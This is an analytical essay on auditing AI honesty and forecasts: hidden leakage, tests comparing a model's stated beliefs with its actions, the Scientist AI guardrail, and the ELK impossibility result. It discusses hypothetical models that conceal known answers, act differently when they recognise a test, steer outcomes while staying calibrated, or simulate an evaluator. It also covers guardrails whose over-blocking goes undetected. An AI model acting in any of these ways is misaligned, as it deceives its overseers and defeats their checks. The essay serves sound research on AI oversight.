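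Developers often check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on events after each model's cutoff, so no answers could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier events than on the later ones, the pattern developers take as a sign of leakage. A model's training data are more informative about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones, and scores alone can't separate this legitimate advantage from leaked answers. If a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on events before its cutoff, its score without leaks could be anything from 0.10 to 1, and adding more questions doesn't narrow this range. To narrow it, an auditor needs outside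 information, such as the scores of a similar model whose training data can't contain the answers.

Even a partial leak can distort a score. Suppose a forecast made without the leak would have been 60% and the event happened, for a Brier score of 0.16. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04, three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

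Live tournaments are vulnerable to correlated questions. Paleka and colleagues describe a model that bets on the winner of an election and answers every related question as if that bet were right. Suppose 100 questions depend on an election with even odds, and each event has a 90% chance if one party wins and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who says 90% every time can expect 0.09 if the first party wins and 0.73 if it loses. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster about half the time. Honest forecasts give the best average Brier score, but a developer who wants to top a leaderboard may do better by gambling.

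Live questions also have to resolve soon. All the questions in the spring tournament resolved by May 2026, so they provide little evidence about forecasts for 2030. Performance may not carry over to other subjects either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. One surprise doesn't refute a 5% forecast. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias, but those forecasts were also correlated because they all depended on how fast AI was improving.

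### Two models with the same record

Suppose an auditor asks two models the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 700 of the answers turn out to be yes. The first model has every correct answer in advance but reports a 70% probability of yes each time. The second has only the base rate for such questions, about 70% yes, and reports that. Both are perfectly calibrated, and both have a Brier score of 0.21.

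In the migraine example, two different worlds could produce the same record. Here the world and the reports are the same, and only the models' knowledge differs. The first model is concealing what it knows and the second is being honest, but their records are identical, so no test that uses only reports and outcomes can distinguish them, however much data or computing power it has.

If a third model scored 0.05, the auditor would know that the questions were predictable and that 70% was not the best available forecast. But this would count equally against both original models, so the auditor still couldn't tell which one had concealed something. Failing to find a better predictor wouldn't prove that there was nothing to conceal, because the answers might depend on something like the secret key in the medical board's case.

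The auditor could instead offer a reward for accuracy. A model that has the answers and aims for the reward should switch to reporting 0% and 100%, which would lower its Brier score from 0.21 to zero. If the score improves as soon as the auditor announces the reward, without new information or further training, the model could have done better all along. It may have been withholding information, or it may not have been trying. If the score stays at 0.21, the model may lack the answers, or it may have an aim that outweighs the reward. Rewards during training are harder to interpret, because training can also teach a model new things.

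A reward for average accuracy penalizes a model only slightly for concealing a few things. Suppose the model knows the answers to all 1,000 questions and reports them except on 10, where it says 70%. If the answer is yes for about 70% of those 10, its average Brier score is 0.0021 instead of zero. Those 10 could be the questions that matter most to the auditor.

### Actions that carry extra information

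The first model's actions might reveal what it believes. Suppose the auditor offers a bet on each question that is worth taking only if the chance of a yes is above 80%. A model that believes the chance is 70% should decline every bet. If the first model instead accepts exactly when the answer is yes, its choices predict the outcomes perfectly, even though its stated probability never changes.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turn this idea into a test. Let θ be the outcome, a the model's action and p its stated probability. If p is what the model believes, then

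$$a \perp \theta \mid p,$$

which means that for someone who already knows p, learning the action doesn't improve a prediction of the outcome. The auditor doesn't have to know what the model wants. The researchers assume only that how much it values an action depends on the action and the outcome, and not on other details of the case. They also allow for some randomness, so the model can tend towards better actions without always choosing the best one.

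The researchers applied the test to GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks involved diagnosing heart disease and diabetes from patients' data, and assessing children with fever or crying in cases simulated from an expert's probability models. The researchers ran each task's 200 cases five times. Each model stated a probability in one conversation and, in a separate one, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

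All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test, but some failures were small. Predicting the outcome from both the action and the stated probability, rather than the stated probability alone, reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 5% for both DeepSeek and GPT-5 with high reasoning. The estimates for DeepSeek and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were uncertain enough that the true average could be zero.

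Failing the test doesn't prove that a model is hiding something. A model that believes 68% in some cases and 72% in others, but rounds both to 70%, will fail if it acts on the difference. A model whose answers vary at random between conversations can also fail, because it may act on a different estimate of the same case from the one it stated.

Passing doesn't prove honesty either. A model that could answer every question correctly will still pass if it reports 70% and bets as if it believed 70%. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated enough agent could deceive them this way, and they prove that no stricter test could solve the problem using only stated probabilities, actions and outcomes from one task. Their second condition requires the model to shift, as p rises, towards actions that are worth relatively more if the event occurs. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this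 condition, and one, Llama on the fever task, clearly violated it. A model that meets both conditions behaves exactly as some near-rational agent would if it sincerely held the stated beliefs.

### One number behind many answers

A model's pretence may be harder to keep up across many kinds of questions than in one. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment will produce the higher average result. For each case, the researchers asked 16 questions. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rougher estimate, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

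Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For decision j, they assume that

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0,$$

where logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z/(1 − z). Together, α and β determine how high the belief has to be before the model is more likely than not to act. A larger β makes the change in behaviour around that point more abrupt. If a model's answers contradict each other too much, no value of z will explain them well.

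The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference.

In the best models, predictions based only on the single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance performance of predictions based on all the other answers. The share was significantly lower in weak models. A stated probability is therefore a good guide to how a strong model will act, at least on questions like these.

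Weak models' decisions also depended on how the choice was worded. Suppose the researchers tell a model to screen a patient if the risk is at least one third, or tell it that missing a case is twice as bad as screening someone unnecessarily, or offer it a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not. All three set the same threshold of one third, but weaker models often required a higher probability to accept the bet. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

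These results show that strong models are consistent, but not that they are honest. If a model knew every answer but always acted on a probability of 70%, its estimated z would be 0.7. Smolin and Wilder also use the stated probabilities to set the scale of z, so if a model always said 60% when it believed 80%, they would estimate z at about 0.6. The only sign of the distortion would be that the model seemed to act at lower probabilities than its instructions specified, which could also happen if the model was bad at following instructions.

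### Contradictions between answers

An auditor can sometimes show that a model is miscalibrated before any outcomes are known by asking it logically related questions. Suppose that, in separate conversations about the same days, a model gives "it will rain" an average probability of 60% and "it will not rain" an average of 50%. The actual frequencies must add up to 100%, so the two averages are off by at least 10 points in total, or an average of 5 per question. The auditor can't tell which average is wrong. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, calls this kind of lower limit on the error a *certificate*.

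The averages can also look fine when the answers can't all be calibrated. Kato gives an example in which a model produces these four pairs equally often:

| Probability of A | Probability of not-A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 0% | 75% |
| 100% | 25% |

Both columns average 50%. But if the first column is calibrated, A happens exactly when the model gives it 100%. Not-A is then certain when the model gives it 75% and impossible when the model gives it 25%, so both of those answers are off by 25 points. Whatever the outcomes are, the average calibration error across the two questions is at least 6.25 points.

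Kato tested four predictors, including a commercial one called Jev, on two public data sets. Seven of the eight combinations of predictor and data set went on to the main test after a pilot, and all seven got positive certificates, from 0.029 to 0.194. Kato also cites an earlier audit in which Jev gave three mutually exclusive labels probabilities that added up to 114% on average. At most one of the three labels can be correct for each case, so Jev's probabilities were too high by an average of at least 4.7 percentage points per label.

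Coherent answers, by contrast, don't show that a model is calibrated. A model that assigns 90% to every event and 10% to its opposite is coherent, but if the events happen 20% of the time, all of its answers are off by 70 points. The model that can answer every question correctly but states 70% confidence is just as coherent, as long as it assigns 30% to the opposite. Kato therefore interprets a certificate of zero as "not refuted".

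Contradictions in individual cases don't always show that a model is miscalibrated, either. If it gave only the first two pairs in the table, its two answers would always add up to 50% or 150%. But both columns would be perfectly calibrated if A happened exactly when the model gave it 100%, so an auditor who counted contradictions would wrongly conclude that the model was miscalibrated.

### Whether a model has a belief to report

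Contradictions also raise doubt about whether a language model has a single belief to report. It may answer one prompt with a number and another with a decision without any common belief behind them. Yamin and colleagues found evidence of this when they checked whether a model's probability of a disease equalled the weighted average of its probabilities after learning one more fact about the patient. The models were usually much less consistent than a statistical method trained on the true probabilities, and those that did well on the action tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

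Even if there is a belief, it may belong to one conversation and not to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If one piece of reasoning leads to about 60% and another to about 80%, it is unclear which number an honest model should report.

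One reply comes from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whom Smolin and Wilder quote. They hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. People also contradict themselves and respond to the wording of a question, yet we still find it useful to attribute beliefs to them. By Goldstein and Lederman's standard, the fact that a single number predicts a strong model's answers is good evidence that the model has beliefs, at least about kidney disease or the identity of a werewolf. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

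Under this definition, even the model that knows every answer but says 70% believes 70%, and conceals nothing, if it would act on 70% in every possible situation. To call it dishonest, we have to identify a situation where it would use the answers, such as when it thinks nobody is watching. Auditors can test only the situations they can create, and a model that recognizes a test can act on 70% during the test.

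Researchers can also look for the answers in the model's internal activity, often with a *probe*, a simple program that learns to use that activity to tell true statements from false ones. But Yamin and colleagues point out that such a probe learns from examples someone has already labelled true or false. The labels add outside information, which makes it harder to interpret what the probe finds as the model's own belief.

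## A safety predictor asked about harms not yet seen

A forecasting tournament can score its entrants because their forecasts don't affect whether the predicted events happen. A safety predictor can rarely be tested this way. If it assigns a high probability of serious harm to an action, people don't take the action, so they never find out whether the prediction was right.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is trying to build such a predictor as part of a system called Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that he launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and that the system was still being built. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its intended use as a guardrail that would analyse another AI system's proposed actions and block any that seem likely to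 cause harm.

### How the guardrail would work

Bengio and colleagues divide the system into three stages:

1. **Rewriting the data.** Software turns training documents into statements that are either true or false. Most become records that someone said something, such as "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" followed by the claim. Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
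2. **Predicting.** A neural network estimates the probability of any statement in a given context. A second component, the Explainer, suggests hidden facts that might matter, and the predictor averages over them. If a document claims x, the Explainer has to include the question of whether x is true.
3. **Deciding what to release.** Ordinary program code, which the paper calls a scaffold, asks the predictor how much each answer or action would add to the risk of harm, and withholds it if the increase is too large.

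The first stage exists only as a list of requirements so far, not as an algorithm.

The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds. If H is the harmful event, c the context and Q the predictor, it calculates

$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{withhold})$$

and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α. For rare harms, Δ is roughly the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With α at 0.1, for example, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the predicted chance of harm from 1 in a million to 1.11 in a million.

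Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kinds of model it can represent. They train it to match the *posterior* (the probabilities given by updating the prior on the data) rather than the true probabilities.

The difference matters most when data are scarce. Suppose people have tried a new kind of action 18 times without harm. If the prior treats every harm rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the posterior probability that the next attempt causes harm is 1/20, or 5%. If the prior instead puts the average harm rate at about 1 in 1,000, the posterior could be 0.1%. The true rate might be zero, or it might be 15%, since at that rate 18 attempts in a row would still be harmless about one time in twenty. A predictor that reports its posterior is honest under either prior, whatever the true rate is.

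### Harms too rare to count

Suppose the developers claim that at most one in a million of the actions their guardrail approves causes serious harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without harm, an auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, so supporting the claim takes about three million harm-free trials. One harm in those trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million.

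Even three million trials without harm provide little evidence about rare actions. If one kind of action makes up 1 in 10,000 of the trials, the auditor has seen it 300 times and can only put an upper bound of 1% on its harm rate. The trials also have to resemble future use. A new version of the AI system that the guardrail supervises may propose actions that none of the trials included.

Refuting the claim takes far less data, since a harm would have only a 1% chance of occurring in the first 10,000 trials if the claim were true. But this refutation requires a harm that the guardrail was supposed to prevent.

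Scoring rules don't help much either. If the true risk is one in a million, a predictor that always outputs zero would approve everything, yet its expected Brier score would be only $10^{-12}$ worse than that of a predictor that outputs the true risk.

### Actions that nobody takes

Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 actions. The guardrail assigns 9,000 of them a 0.1% chance of harm and allows them. It assigns the other 1,000 a 20% chance and blocks them. Nine of the allowed actions cause harm, which is the number its estimates predicted.

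The auditor has some evidence that the guardrail is right about the allowed actions, but none about the blocked ones. If its 20% estimate for the 1,000 blocked actions is right, blocking them prevented about 200 harms. If they were all harmful, it prevented 1,000 harms, and if they were all harmless, it prevented none and stopped 1,000 useful actions. The record would be the same in all three cases. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the predictor's decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome.

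Excessive caution is harder to detect than excessive confidence, because an action that the guardrail blocks produces no outcome, while a harmful action that it wrongly approves does. The missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a good record is due to the guardrail. A year without harm could mean that it caught every dangerous action or that the AI system never proposed one.

A lender with the same problem can approve some rejected applicants at random and see who repays. If the auditor released 100 randomly chosen blocked actions, they could estimate the harm rate among blocked actions with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. But if the prediction was right, those releases would cause about 20 harms. The auditor could run the actions in a simulated environment instead, but the harm rate there may differ from the real one.

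Δ is even harder to check because it compares what happens if the scaffold releases an answer with what happens if it doesn't, and only one of these ever happens. A randomized experiment could estimate the average difference, but it would need some 760 million cases in each arm to distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from one about 10% higher by two standard errors.

### Questions that outcomes never settle

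Some questions a guardrail needs answered have no outcome to check the answer against. Bengio and colleagues class people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable. The risk may depend heavily on whether a user meant to misuse an answer, but the auditor can see only what the user did.

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a system publishes the probability q that attackers will break into a company's network this month, and the staff work harder on security when q is higher, so that the actual probability is 0.6 − 0.5q. If nobody saw the forecast, 60% would be right. If the system publishes 60%, the staff's response lowers the probability to 30%, and the forecast looks badly wrong. The only published forecast that matches the actual probability is 40%.

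Bengio and colleagues make this a condition on what the scaffold releases. A published value q should satisfy

$$q=Q(y\mid x,\ \text{publish } q),$$

so that the predictor still endorses q after allowing for the effect of publishing it. There may be several such values. If a bank fails with probability 95% whenever the published risk is at least half, and with probability 5% otherwise, then both 5% and 95% are correct once published. Outcomes would confirm either number, so they can't show which one the system should have published. There may also be no such value, as with the weather in Oakes's example, where it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The scaffold then picks a value that comes as close as possible.

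Michael Kim and Juan Perdomo have adapted outcome indistinguishability to predictions that can affect outcomes. They assume *outcome performativity*, meaning that a prediction may affect a case's outcome but not its description. The predictor gives a separate probability for each decision that could follow, and distinguishers that are given the decision try to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. This solves the problem of the network forecast, where staff respond differently in different months. It can't test probabilities for decisions that nobody has made in similar cases, so the predictions about blocked actions remain untested.

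### Training without a stake in the result

Since outcomes can't establish whether the guardrail is safe, Bengio and colleagues base their safety argument on how it is trained. They require *consequence-invariant* training, in which nothing may reward, rank or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast those consequences.

One of their examples shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. A marker moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time. Before each step, a predictor publishes the chance that the marker will go right, and this published chance becomes the actual chance as long as it lies between 25% and 75%. The predictor could steer the marker to +10 by publishing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. All its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, so an auditor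 who checked them against outcomes would find nothing wrong.

The formal definition of consequence-invariance rules this predictor out. It requires a predictor to treat futures alike when relabelling one as the other leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. In the example, swapping left and right is such a relabelling, so a predictor that publishes 75% at −5 must publish 25% at +5. But steering to +10 requires 75% at both. A predictor that steers towards zero still passes the test. The paper requires this symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

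An auditor would have to check the requirement by inspecting how the developers trained the system. Bengio and colleagues concede that compliance is difficult to certify from behaviour. The requirement also limits how developers may use an outcome audit. They may not deploy ten versions and keep the one whose predictions turned out best, because that would select a predictor by its consequences. They may add the outcomes to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

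### What the predictor is supposed to get right

The paper argues that for observable statements whose truth follows from the data, the predictor's answers approach those of an ideal posterior, given enough data and computing power. An example is a statement about the output of a program that nobody has run.

The guarantee is weaker for uncertain and unobservable statements. We may never learn whether a user intends harm, but "the posterior probability that this user intends harm is below 5%" is either true or false, because the prior and the data determine the posterior. The predictor can be right about that statement even if it is wrong about the user's intent. If its estimate of the posterior is off by at most 1 percentage point, a prediction below 4% shows that the posterior is below 5%.

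A margin of 1 percentage point is useless for a risk of one in a million, which requires an error smaller than one in a million. The paper's guarantee against overconfidence has a similar weakness. A failure occurs when, for example, the predictor assigns less than 5% probability to something that has a posterior probability above 10%. Under the guarantee, the share of all questions with such failures approaches zero as training continues. But if only one question in a million concerns a catastrophic action, the predictor could fail on every one of those and still have a failure rate of one in a million.

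Both results assume that the predictor converges to the posterior. Nobody can check this directly, because calculating the exact posterior over so many statements is intractable.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor along the way. It groups predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are random, before training. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

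$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\le C\times R.$$

If at most one random predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, then at most one training run in a million yields a dangerous predictor. The proof is a short sum over the bands. Showing that C and R are small is the difficult part.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, each through 100 replies that a guardrail wrongly judges safe. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. They present this as an illustration and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

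But the number depends entirely on that independence. A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so one flaw can cause thousands of errors. If 1% of predictors systematically underrate psychological harm, and that flaw alone produces all 10,000 errors, then 1% of predictors make all of them. An appendix includes a version of this caveat, that the sparsity can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss.

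The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training does not reward predictors for being dangerous. Training might still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if the features it does reward correlate with dangerous errors.

The theorem also defines danger by the posterior, not by what happens. Suppose a new material is toxic but nothing in the data suggests it. The posterior gives it a low risk, and a predictor that matches the posterior and approves its use counts as safe. For harms that nobody has yet seen, a user most needs to know whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards, and Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems don't settle this.

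Even if the predictor matched the posterior exactly, checking answers one by one wouldn't ensure that the guardrail is safe over its whole period of use. Safety over the whole period is a further assumption. If 100 successive answers each raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1, the guardrail approves them all, but together they could raise the chance of harm from one in a million to about 2%.

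### Which premises a test could reach

The paper proposes testing its argument by training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if researchers found none. They can't estimate R for the bands that matter by drawing networks at random and counting, because random networks almost never have a low loss.

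The paper's other premises differ in how far outcomes can test them:

| Premise | What outcomes can show |
|---|---|
| Predictions are calibrated on questions that often resolve | Can support or refute it, within a margin |
| The mechanisms behind past events also govern future ones | Can refute it once the future events happen |
| The predictor treats "x is true" as different from "people say x" | Can refute it, on questions that people get wrong and measurements settle |
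| The posterior recognizes the relevant hazards | Can refute it, but perhaps only through a harm |
| The predictor is close to the posterior | Nothing directly, except in small artificial problems where someone can calculate the posterior |
| Training ignored consequences | Nothing; an auditor has to inspect the training |
| Dangerous predictors are rare, and training doesn't favour them | Almost nothing; a search through many trained predictors could refute it |

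LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also says that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. That can't be true of accuracy measured by outcomes, because a predictor can steer events and still be perfectly calibrated, as the marker on the number line shows.

### Honest answers and approved answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study the more general question of whether training can make an AI system report what it believes about things its developers can't check. Paul Christiano and colleagues posed this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both the 2026 paper and the one on Scientist AI.

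The paper describes the system and its surroundings with a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables in which arrows show what affects what. Some variables are facts about the world, some are the system's decisions, and one is the reward the system receives in training. In the paper's example, a system reads a report of temperature, rain and wind measurements and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements but doesn't appear in the report. The developers can't see it either, so the reward can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

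Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if the system assigns it the highest probability. A football referee who relies on an assistant with 99% accuracy is honest but not truthful when he repeats one of the assistant's mistakes. A referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that his assistants took bribes is also honest.

If a system is capable enough and its observations determine the correct answer, its honest answer is the true one. Rewarding true answers might therefore train such a system to be honest, but developers can only reward answers that an *evaluator*, such as a human expert, judges to be true.

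Suppose a system learns to say whether computer code is correct, and an engineer grades its answers. A *robustly capable* system is one that maximizes its reward under any change in conditions. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer makes predictable mistakes, every such system will repeat them. They call such a system an evaluation simulator, because it says what the evaluator would say.

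Their main theorem covers an engineer who makes no mistakes during training. Suppose she grades 10,000 simple programs correctly. An honest system, which reports its belief, and an evaluation simulator, which predicts her verdict, both get full marks, and they would on any number of similar programs. They differ only when a later program has a flaw too subtle for her to notice. The honest system calls that program incorrect, while the simulator calls it correct. If the training method selects systems only by how well they do in training, it may produce either one.

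This case resembles that of the two language models with identical records, except that here the records differ outside training. The theorem shows only that training *may* produce the simulator, not how probable that is, and it depends almost entirely on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly by what developers know, requiring that training could yield either system as far as developers can tell. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, so the theorem would not apply to a developer who could show that her method favours honest systems.

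Developers could also base rewards on both a system's answers and its internal workings, although they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Another option is to give evaluators better instruments. For example, astronomers could only infer Neptune's position until Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in 1846. But some facts will always be impossible to check, and the theorem applies as long as the evaluator errs under some conditions that training didn't include.

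The paper assumes throughout that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, it isn't clear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the system's model of the world.

### How far the two papers conflict

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to Scientist AI, citing an earlier version of the proposal. Bengio and colleagues address the ELK problem in general. They say that their design solves part of it and that their safety guarantees don't require a full solution.

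Much of the apparent conflict comes from different standards. Friedl and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, training can't guarantee honesty. Bengio and colleagues claim only that a dangerous predictor is very unlikely. A method that fails once in a billion runs is consistent with both claims.

The papers also assume different kinds of training. In one, an evaluator rewards individual answers. Bengio and colleagues need no evaluator, because the prior and the data determine the right answer to every question, including questions about hidden facts. They require a training objective that only the exact posterior minimizes. Training that reached this minimum would favor the posterior over an evaluation simulator, which would have a higher loss wherever the evaluator's view differed from the posterior. In practice, however, training can check only some questions and stops before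 the minimum. Two predictors that agree on every question checked can still differ on others.

The disagreement is about how likely the evaluation simulator is. Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous predictors to be rare because they need many coordinated errors. An evaluation simulator makes all its errors by following one simple rule, so the calculation that gave $10^{-20000}$ doesn't apply to it. So they have to argue that Scientist AI won't learn this rule. Their argument is that the truth of a claim explains measurements, repeated reports and contradictions between sources more simply than a separate account of what each person says. This seems plausible where measurements are plentiful, but it is weaker where nearly all the evidence is text by people who share the same mistake. They treat the argument as an assumption that needs testing.

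The papers also define honesty differently. Friedl and colleagues ask for the single most likely answer. If a system gives an action a 40% chance of causing a disaster, its honest answer to "Will this cause a disaster?" is no, the same as if the chance were one in a million. A guardrail needs the probability, which Bengio and colleagues do ask for. But they compare it with the posterior, not with what the network has worked out internally, and they accept that the network may hold knowledge that never appears in its answers. According to a summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Withheld knowledge, like a lie, could harm a guardrail's users.

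*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the earlier proposal, objects instead that a system can't learn what causes what just by observing, because the same correlations fit several causal explanations. The post also warns that honest advice can be dangerous, for instance if the system's answer to "How can cancer be cured?" includes building an AI agent to do it. A commenter replied to the first point that causes usually come before their effects and that people's own causal language is usually right. The post's author answered that this would make the system an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

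The 2026 paper partly addresses both concerns. The guardrail is supposed to withhold answers that would add too much risk if released. The data can include experiments that other people have run, and the scaffold can gather more information without rewarding the predictor for the results. That may be enough for the predictor to learn a drug's effects from clinical trials. But if an action is too dangerous for anyone to try, the predictor still has to infer its effects from milder cases.
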